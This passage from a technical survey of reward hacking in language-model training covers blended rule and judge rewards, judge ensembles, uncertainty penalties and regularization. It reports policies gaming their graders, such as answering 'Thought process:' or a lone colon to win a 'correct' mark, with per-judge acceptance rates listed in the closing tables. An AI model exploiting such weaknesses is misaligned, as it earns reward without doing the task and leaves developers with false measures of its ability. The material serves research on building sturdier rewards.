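Even so, training on these hard MATH problems worked better with a hackable score than without one. The model scored 49.4 on GSM8K after training with the rule alone, 64.5 with the product and 68.0 with VeriGate.

Finally, they mixed the two signals on every prompt by multiplying the rule's result by a weight between 0 and 1 and adding it to each step's score. Increasing the weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Like Tao and colleagues' results with weighted sums, this suggests that where each signal is applied matters more than the exact weights.

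### Constraints and preferences in instruction following

Instruction following suits a blended reward because code can check only some of the requirements, as in Kimi K2's training. The technical report on Zhipu AI's *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a reward for such tasks that uses rules, a trained reward model and a critique model. It reports no clear reward hacking up to about 1,000 training steps. This is a developer's observation about one system, without runs that leave out one part at a time, so it can't show which part prevented hacking. It also can't show whether the policy would have found a loophole with more training.

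Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that when checkable constraints are the main reward, the policy can prioritize the constraint over the task, for instance by including the required keywords but giving a less useful answer. They therefore used a reward model to adjust the reward for responses that satisfied the constraints, raising it for good responses and lowering it for poor ones. As in HERO's upper band, a high preference score can't make up for a failed check.

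*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) derives its rules from human preferences. A reasoning model compares pairs of responses, infers why people preferred one of them, and turns the reasons into a list of rules. During training, a language model checks each response against the list, and the result is added to a reward model's score. In controlled comparisons, this worked better than the reward model alone. But because a language model decides whether a response obeys each rule, the reward combines two learned judgements without the protection of a deterministic check.

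### Choosing the reward by type of task

Many developers avoid blending by giving each type of task its own reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early example. The developers use rules wherever these can validate an answer, as in maths problems with a boxed result or code with test cases. A reward model handles the rest, either by comparing the response with a reference answer or, for tasks like creative writing, by judging it without one. The developers say they prefer rules because rules resist manipulation, but the report doesn't test this against a policy trained with a different division of tasks.

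The training runs in *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) come closer to a test, though they weren't designed as one. Su wanted to teach models to decline unanswerable questions without losing other skills. A rule graded maths problems, while GPT-4o graded general-knowledge questions from the HotpotQA dataset and the decisions to decline. Su trained each of four models separately on four mixtures of tasks: only maths, only HotpotQA, and two that combined all the tasks, with 40% or 45% of the training on HotpotQA.

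All but one of the 16 runs looked normal. In the exception, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, the score on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions also graded by GPT-4o, jumped from around 5% to around 95% after about 400 steps. In a later check on 150 questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

The model had learned a style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headers and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 22% and 13% in the other runs. GPT-4o's grades barely changed when Su repeated the test five times.

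Su then had GPT-4o add headers and bullet points to other models' responses without changing their answers. The untrained Qwen3-4B's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The judge favoured structured answers, unless the rewriting also added correct facts, which Su doesn't appear to have checked.

The hacked run used no rule, and neither of the mixtures produced a hack in any model. This is only weak evidence that the maths rewards prevented hacking, because the other three models trained only on HotpotQA didn't hack the judge either. Twelve runs used this judge for HotpotQA, and four of them used it alone, so a single hack occurring at random would have been in one of those four a third of the time.

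Less exposure to the judge is another possible explanation. The mixtures devoted less than half of their training to HotpotQA, so a policy would have needed more steps to learn the same trick. A maths rule isn't applied to factual questions, so it can't penalise a made-up "Key context" section in those answers. It could help only if the habit spread to maths and made the maths answers worse.

Su later replaced the judge's long prompt, full of examples and special cases, with a five-line instruction to check whether the answer means the same as the reference. Many further runs showed no hacking. Since the models, data and prompts also varied, this doesn't establish that the shorter prompt stopped the hacking.

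## Using several learned judges at once

A trick that fools one judge, such as a lone "{", may fail on another. If a developer scores every response with several judges (an ensemble), the policy needs a trick that works on enough of them at once.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts 2.8%. If all three accept the same 10%, the vote also accepts 10%, and the second and third judges use more compute without catching any more wrong answers.

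### Mean, median and minimum

Reward models output scores instead of votes, so a developer needs an aggregation function to combine several scores into one reward. The simplest is the mean. The median takes the middle score, and the minimum takes the lowest. The table shows all three for invented scores from five reward models.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
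| Correct answer | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct answer that one model dislikes | 2, 1, 2, 1, −3 | 0.6 | 1 | −3 |
| Trick that fools one model | 12, −1, 0, −1, 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Trick that fools all five | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 |

One wild overestimate is enough to put the first trick ahead under the mean. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, point out. But it also lets one mistaken model sink a correct answer. No function helps against the last trick. (Another option, subtracting the spread between the scores from their mean, belongs to the next section.)

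When judges only accept or reject, taking the minimum of their verdicts is the "both" connection described earlier, and taking the median of an odd number of verdicts is a majority vote.

The median and minimum make sense only if the reward models share a zero point, and ordinary training doesn't give them one. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one. The standard formula for the probability that response y₂ beats y₁ on prompt x is

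P(y₂ beats y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction.

Suppose model A scores two answers 11 and 10, and model B scores them 1 and 3. The minimum scores for the two answers are 1 and 3, both from B, so the second answer wins and A has no influence. Adding ten points to both of B's scores would leave the gap between them unchanged, but the minimums would become 11 and 10, and the first answer would win. The mean favours the second answer by half a point in both cases.

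*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives the reward models' scores a common zero by adding a small penalty during training on the square of the sum of each pair's two scores, which pulls the scores towards zero. The mean of several models' scores doesn't need a common zero to rank responses to the same prompt, but, like any sum of scores, it needs a common scale.

### Five pretraining runs, each fine-tuned five times

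Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to know how different the members of an ensemble have to be. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. An ensemble could contain five models from the same pretraining run or one from each run.

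The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out examples from the usual data. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often gave their top scores to different outputs. When a policy wrote 16 summaries of a post, two of the largest reward models from the same pretraining run scored the same summary highest 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two from different runs.

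Human preference data doesn't determine how a judge should score responses unlike those in the data. For such responses, the judge has to rely on features it learned in pretraining. Judges from the same pretraining run start fine-tuning with identical features, so they tend to overrate the same responses.

This difference carried over to the ensembles. In one test, the policy wrote 64 summaries of each post and the reward models picked the one with the highest mean score. A larger reward model then compared the pick with an ordinary summary from the same policy. The pick won 90% of the time with an ensemble across pretraining runs, 87.3% with an ensemble across fine-tuning runs, and 85.3% with a single model. For the pretraining ensemble, using the median or minimum score instead of the mean did slightly worse, at 88.9% and 88.3%.

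Picking from 64 summaries doesn't change the policy, but reinforcement learning can move it much further towards whatever the ensemble overrates. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score after reinforcement learning on the summary task. The ensembles used the mean, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model was at its weakest.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble across fine-tuning runs | Ensemble across pretraining runs |
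|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Ensembles did better than single judges at every model size, although the type of ensemble made little difference for the largest models. With the smallest models, even the more diverse ensemble didn't prevent reward hacking. Tripling the penalty raised the score of the policy trained with that ensemble from −0.82 to −0.34, so the lower penalty had allowed the policy to get worse.

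These scores may overstate the ensembles' performance, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, as a judge. The ensembles still scored better, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking.

### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in style that the more diverse ensembles had failed to prevent. They found several:

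- Policies trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and training raised the share to roughly 50%.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the source also doubled.
- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A summary that leaves out the figures can't get them wrong.

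The preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so every judge in the ensemble could learn that longer is better. None of the summaries were as long as those the policy ended up writing, so the judges couldn't learn from the data when a summary is too long. Judges in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data. Far from that data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and the policy moves there because the scores are highest there.

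The use of lists is harder to explain, since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. It was also less uniform across policies. Policies trained on three of the five individual models came to use lists in about 50% of their responses, as did the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind this. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all judges share and a part u of its own, with the parts independent. For J judges,

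variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 4, a single judge has an error variance of 5. Averaging five judges reduces it to 1.8 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.04, but no number of judges can bring it below 1.

The judges' scores alone are not enough to identify an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives lists an extra point, either lists are one point better or all the judges have the same bias, and the scores are identical either way. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, finding a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

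### Judges from different developers

Combining judges built by different companies might help more than combining the T5 models, which shared an architecture and preference data. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, training a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school maths problems without an answer key. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator answered "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?"

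When the policy evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions were full of repeated answers and empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, using the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found templates that most of the evaluators approved.

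The result is especially damaging because averaging logarithms gives extra weight to low probabilities. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of only 0.29. One evaluator that consistently gave the templates a very low probability could therefore have kept them from getting a high reward. However, the test covered only one task and all four evaluators were small, so stronger judges might resist the templates for longer.

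Shared errors can also make an ensemble reject good answers. In the trivia experiments by Yue and Vance, training with strict judges led models to decline questions about the capitals of former states. When the reward was instead a majority vote of five judges from different developers, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about such capitals, and the resulting models declined 85% and 95% of the questions about them whose answers they had known. The vote did no better than single judges because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. Among four of them, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

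### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap costs. Nine large models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

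effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many judges with this correlation a developer adds, the total stays below 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

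Using judges from different companies made little difference, because two judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than two from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which lowered the total to 1.9 votes.

Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous items, on which people disagree too, but Kohli estimated that small groups of human annotators were worth between four and six votes on the same datasets. The nine judges were also tested on ordinary items, whereas training pushes a policy toward responses that fool the judges together. An average correlation doesn't show how easy those responses are to find.

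### Correcting for what the judges share

If judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, a statistical model might be able to identify and remove it. *CARE: Confounder-Aware Aggregation for Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, which is unrelated to the rubric method of the same name. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden factors that affect several judges, and estimates both without being given the correct answers. With 11 to 20 small judges, it beat majority voting on most of 12 benchmarks and reduced error by up to 26.8%.

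The researchers also tested the new method on strings that trick judges into accepting an empty answer. A majority vote accepted "Thought process:" 67.4% of the time, and the new method never did. The new method also rejected one punctuation mark every time. It still accepted the other four strings 37% to 50% of the time.

Kohli's results were much less encouraging. Established ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges, even with weights set using the correct answers. A method that accounted for correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

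Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement and note that neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning. The studies conflict partly because one measured improvement over a majority vote and the other measured the remaining distance from independence. Kohli also did not test the method of Zhao and colleagues.

To separate quality from bias, one version of that method assumes that quality causes the most shared variation in the scores. This is plausible for ordinary responses, but during training a policy may learn a style that all the judges reward. The style could then cause most of the shared variation, and the method would wrongly count it as quality. Collecting a small set of human ratings can remove the need for this assumption.

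### Merging several reward models into one

Ensembles take a lot of compute to run because every model has to score every response. Averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores leaves only one model to run. WARM (weight averaged reward models) introduced this approach in 2024, using reward models trained under different conditions.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the variety of several judges into one model. They start with a fine-tuned language model and copy some of its internal layers eight times. One of these copies, called experts, processes every token (a word or part of a word), while a router chooses which of the other seven to use. After training on human preferences, they merge the eight experts into one set of layers, giving the always-active expert a weight of 0.75. The merged model takes 382 milliseconds per batch, the same as an ordinary reward model, while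 an ensemble of four takes 1,544.

A 1.1-billion-parameter policy generally scored higher on a larger reward model when trained with the best versions of the merged model than when trained with WARM or a mean or minimum ensemble. The advantage in the policies' responses was small. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the best version's policy to the mean ensemble's in 22% of comparisons, preferred the ensemble's in 18%, and called the rest ties. The larger model's scores still fell after peaking, so merging reduced reward hacking but did not end it.

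The eight experts are copies of the same layers and learn from the same preferences, so they have very little diversity by the standards of Eisenstein and colleagues. Merging them also leaves only one score, so a developer can no longer take a median or see whether the experts disagreed.

### What a rule adds

Unlike the judges, an answer-matching program has no pretraining. Its mistakes come mostly from notation and are unrelated to a solution's confidence or length. It will still reject a long, confident solution with the wrong final number, even if every judge overrates it. It can also show whether answers that all the judges rate highly are correct more often, which is the kind of outside evidence Afrin and Shihab call for. They recommend checking judges against two different kinds of evidence, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, because random noise in a single source looks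 the same as an error that all the judges share.

Rentschler and Roberts found that a small amount of evidence of this kind helped more than three extra judges, which had not prevented the collapse. They returned to using the policy as its own evaluator but included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they included the answer for 10% of problems and declined only slightly when they included it for 1%.

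Surprisingly, 1% was enough, even though Egashira and colleagues needed a correct checker on every second step to prevent their worst collapse. The logarithmic reward may explain the difference. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, which adds about 0.09 to the reward. On a problem where the evaluator can detect that the answer is wrong, the probability might fall to 0.0001, which lowers the reward by about 9. One such problem in a hundred would cancel the gain from the other 99. With rewards of 0 and 1, a rare check couldn't have such a large effect.

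A program that measures style doesn't offer the same protection. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs that score features such as structure, readability and relevance. Adding eight of them to the language-model judges improved the combined scores on a fixed dataset, but the programs have their own systematic biases. A program that gives points for structure would probably reward the same lists that the T5 reward models overrated.

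## Lowering the reward where the judge is uncertain

If five reward models give the same response very different scores, some of them must be wrong about it. Taking the mean discards this warning. A developer can use it by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

penalised reward = r − k·s

Here r is the score, s estimates how uncertain the judge is about this response, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Judges tend to be least reliable on responses unlike those they were trained on, so the penalty should reduce the reward for unfamiliar ways of fooling the judge.

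The table applies the formula to the invented scores from the previous section. Here r is the mean of the five reward models' scores, s is their standard deviation, and k is 1.

| Response | Five scores | r | s | r − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| Correct answer that one model dislikes | 2, 1, 2, 1, −3 | 0.6 | 1.85 | −1.25 |
| Trick that fools one model | 12, −1, 0, −1, 0 | 2.0 | 5.02 | −3.02 |
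| Trick that fools all five | 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.4 | 0.49 | 2.91 |

The penalty moves the trick that fools one model from second place to last. The trick that fools all five loses only 0.49 points, the same as the first correct answer, and stays in first place.

In GRPO, the uncertainty penalty cancels out once every response to a prompt contains the same trick, because all of them lose about the same amount of reward, so the penalty has to discourage the trick while it is still rare.

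### Between the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the penalty are versions of one formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on a reward model fitted to human preferences.) For scores rᵢ, the formula is

reward = −β log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β))

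A very large β gives the mean of the possible scores, and a β close to zero gives their minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is the mean minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance.

A bell curve poorly describes the scores when a trick fools only some of the judges. With β at 1, the full formula gives the third response in the table a reward of −0.40. The variance version gives −10.6, although no judge scored the response below −1. Five scores are also too few to estimate the variance well. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71%, but still recommend the variance version for small ensembles because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

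### Early success with synthetic preferences

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first study to test such penalties on language models. Overoptimization is another name for reward hacking. To measure true quality cheaply, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. They had it compare pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, then trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on its choices. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the choices to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

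"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. It compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It tested each method first by picking the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, then by reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on.

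When used to pick the best answer, all three ensembles beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to over-optimization, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which slowed learning considerably. With noisy labels, the spread of the scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but the variance penalty limited that growth to about 20%, as intended.

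The sample answers are less reassuring. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a shorter and more varied answer, but wrongly placed the airport 70 miles east of the city. Reward models this small probably can't detect that error, so it would be unlikely to make their scores differ.

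The experiment also favours the method in two ways. The wrong labels were random, whereas human errors often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer responses. And the gold model defined quality, so any bias it had counted as correct.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data for two of their three tasks, found less benefit from the penalty. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, and did slightly better than the plain mean only with smaller reward models on the summary task. The reward models disagreed more as training went on, so their spread contained some information, but it didn't help detect the lists and overlong summaries that every model rewarded.

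### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids training separate models for the ensemble by attaching five adapters, small sets of extra parameters, to one shared model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this meant training only 1.25% as many parameters as the full model has.

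Ordinary adapters were too alike. The spread of their scores rose quickly early in training and then barely distinguished good responses from over-optimized ones. The researchers therefore added a training term that pushes the adapters' parameters in different directions. On a summary task with a synthetic gold reward, a policy trained on the adapters' mean score still over-optimized badly, but subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the mean eliminated the over-optimization.

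In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), the ensemble members share even more of the model. Each has only its own final layer, and the method takes the minimum score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that judges from the same pretraining run overrate the same responses, so members that share nearly everything should have this problem too.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Just before it outputs a score, the model represents the response as a list of numbers, e. Their estimate measures how unusual that list is compared with the training data:

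s = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

The matrix M is a small constant times the identity matrix, plus the sum of eeᵀ over all the training responses, and b is a constant. Suppose e has two entries, and the training data contains 100 responses at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). If the small constant is 1, the diagonal entries of M are 101 and 2. A new response at (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.10b, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.71b, about seven times as much.

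In tests with human preference data, human annotators and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained with this penalty won 50% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 30%. Against a policy penalised by the spread of three smaller reward models, it won 64% and lost 26%. The margins were much narrower on dialogue, at 33.5% to 27% against ordinary PPO and 39.5% to 31% against the other penalised policy.

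*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses that are far from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds rewards from a few non-negative factors, which is meant to express uncertainty and suppress length and style biases.

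Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use its prediction error on a new response as the penalty. They tested this by picking the best of 512 answers, without training a policy. On grade-school maths, adding the penalty to the reward model raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On a set of varied reasoning problems, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with both, and 22.1% with the penalty alone. The reward model was evidently misleading on those problems, since choosing the most typical answer worked better without it.

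*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the advantage instead of the reward. Its reward model outputs a range of plausible scores, and the wider the range, the less the response influences the update. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A wordy answer full of bold text scores 20, a good short answer scores 8, and the group mean is 9. Standard GRPO gives them advantages of +1.66 and −0.15. The new method reduces the wordy answer's advantage almost to zero, but the good answer's advantage remains negative because the method still subtracts the ordinary group mean. The paper reports only tests of the reward model on fixed data, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

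| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Cost while the policy trains |
|---|---|
| Separate reward models | Every model stays in memory and scores every response |
| Adapters on one model | One large model in memory, but every adapter scores every response |
| Last layer of one model | One pass, plus about d² operations for a list of d numbers |
| Feature predictor (Yu and colleagues) | Extra computation of the same order as scoring the response |
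| Range of scores (Pan and colleagues) | One pass |

### Why the penalty misses shared biases

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble's spread tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data, where its members can all make the same mistake.

Suppose five reward models all score longer summaries higher, adding 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words. A summary with 200 extra words gains 20 points on average, while the standard deviation rises to only 2.8. Because the average grows faster than the standard deviation, subtracting k times the standard deviation still leaves longer summaries with higher rewards unless k is above about 7. A penalty on the variance eventually stops extra length from raising the reward, because variance grows with the square of the extra length. With a weight of 0.5, this happens at 500 extra words.

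The last-layer estimate can fail in a similar way. If extra length moves e further along a direction that is common in the training data, the score and the uncertainty both grow in proportion, and the score can easily grow faster.

Theoretical guarantees often don't cover biases that judges share. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, assumes that the reward model's score equals the true reward plus zero-mean random noise. A preference for length that is present in every training set violates this assumption. The uncertainty penalty therefore works better against the quirks of a single judge than against surface features that most judges reward.

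### Staying close to the starting policy

A more common precaution is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. It subtracts

β log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy)

from the reward of each response. This requires no estimate of the judge's uncertainty, but it also ignores what the judge gets wrong. Suppose the starting policy writes lists in 8% of its responses. Switching entirely to lists, with no other change, costs β × log(1/0.08), or about 2.5β. At the coefficient of 0.01 mentioned above, that is 0.025 points, so a judge with even a slight fondness for lists would outweigh it.

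Zhai and colleagues point out another weakness of the KL penalty. If the current policy is less likely than the starting policy to write a certain bad response, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. If the policy still produces that response and the judge overrates it, the bonus raises the reward further.

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove a related result for methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. In their example, a good answer appears in many comparisons and a poor one appears in a single comparison, which it wins by chance. Several popular methods then give the poor answer too much weight, even when they keep the policy close to its starting point.

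### Avoiding steep regions of the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change how the policy learns and leave the reward alone. They argue that hacks often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change such as an extra bracket moves the score sharply. True quality should change more gradually, so a steep slope suggests that the judge is wrong. If J is the expected reward and ∇J is its gradient, which describes how J changes with the policy's parameters, training maximises

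J − γ‖∇J‖²

At each update, the method computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes it again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows which way the slope flattens. The extra computation raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1%.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that received the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

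| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the size of the gradient jumped as the hacking began. Gradient regularization prevented the hacking and beat the KL penalty in every column. But both policies did better with the rule and no regularization than with the judge and the best regularization, so where a rule can grade the answers, using it helps more than regularizing training against a weak judge.

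Gradient regularization also helped with the rule-based reward, which gave points for format as well as correctness. The unregularized policy concentrated on format, which was easier. The regularized policy followed the format slightly less well but got more answers right.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favour flat regions where the reward is wrong, though they did not see this happen. A judge that adds a little to the score for each extra sentence could create such a region. Their theory also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, which is doubtful in maths, where one digit can make an answer wrong.

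### Good answers that look unfamiliar

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward for unusual insights as well as unusual tricks. In the first table, the correct answer that one model scores low falls from 0.6 to −1.25, far below the trick that all the models score highly. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize good responses too heavily when they differ slightly from the training data, and that it may discourage exploration in general.

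A penalty for unfamiliarity may hurt good answers more than it first appears. Rashidinejad and Tian show that good answers with few comparisons can also score badly by chance, and the penalty would lower their scores further. To address this, they adjust the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons gradually stop influencing the policy.

Zhang and colleagues try to limit how cautious the penalty is. Penalizing each response separately treats every response as if it had its lowest plausible reward, although there may be no single reward function that scores them all that low. Their full method instead looks for the one plausible reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. On Reddit summaries, it won 67% of comparisons against the response-by-response penalty and lost 30%. It beat ordinary PPO by 57 percentage points, but it also used good reference summaries,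 which ordinary PPO did not. It beat a version of PPO with the same references by only 16 points.

HERO does the opposite by giving more weight to prompts whose scores vary, but it measures variation between responses, not between judges. A method cited by Hahami and colleagues uses uncertainty to decide which responses to send to a stronger judge, so an unusual good answer can still receive its full reward. The stronger judge would never receive a trick that all the initial judges confidently accept.

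## Retraining the judge on answers that fooled it

An uncertainty penalty can't catch a trick that the judge accepts with confidence, but a developer can also retrain the judge. The developer collects responses that the judge wrongly accepted, labels them as wrong, trains the judge on them, and then resumes training the policy. If the policy finds another trick, the developer repeats the process.

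A fixed judge may also become less accurate as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's.

Labelling is the difficult step, because the judge can't be used to identify its own mistakes. Rules can label answers easily, but their acceptances are much more reliable than their rejections. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the Math-Verify checker on 1,098 labelled responses to maths problems. It accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, and rejected 738, of which 204 were correct. Its acceptances were therefore wrong about 4% of the time and its rejections about 28%. A judge trained on those rejections would learn the rule's mistakes, so the methods below find or make their wrong answers in other ways.

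### Judges that accept a colon

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a failed training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions using REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which was given the reference answer to each question. During training, the 7B model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and another 3% consisted only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

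The researchers then submitted ten such strings as complete answers to every question in five test sets. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases, including the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | ":" on MATH | "Thought process:" on MATH | Average, all strings and test sets | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
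| Llama-3-70B | 91.7% | 88.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.6% | 87.8% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 43.4% | 38.6% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.6% | 23.8% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-verifier | 8.3% | 55.2% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
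| Master-RM-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The average acceptance rate is misleading here because a single working string is enough for a policy to exploit. General-verifier accepted fewer than 10% of the strings overall, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of competition problems.

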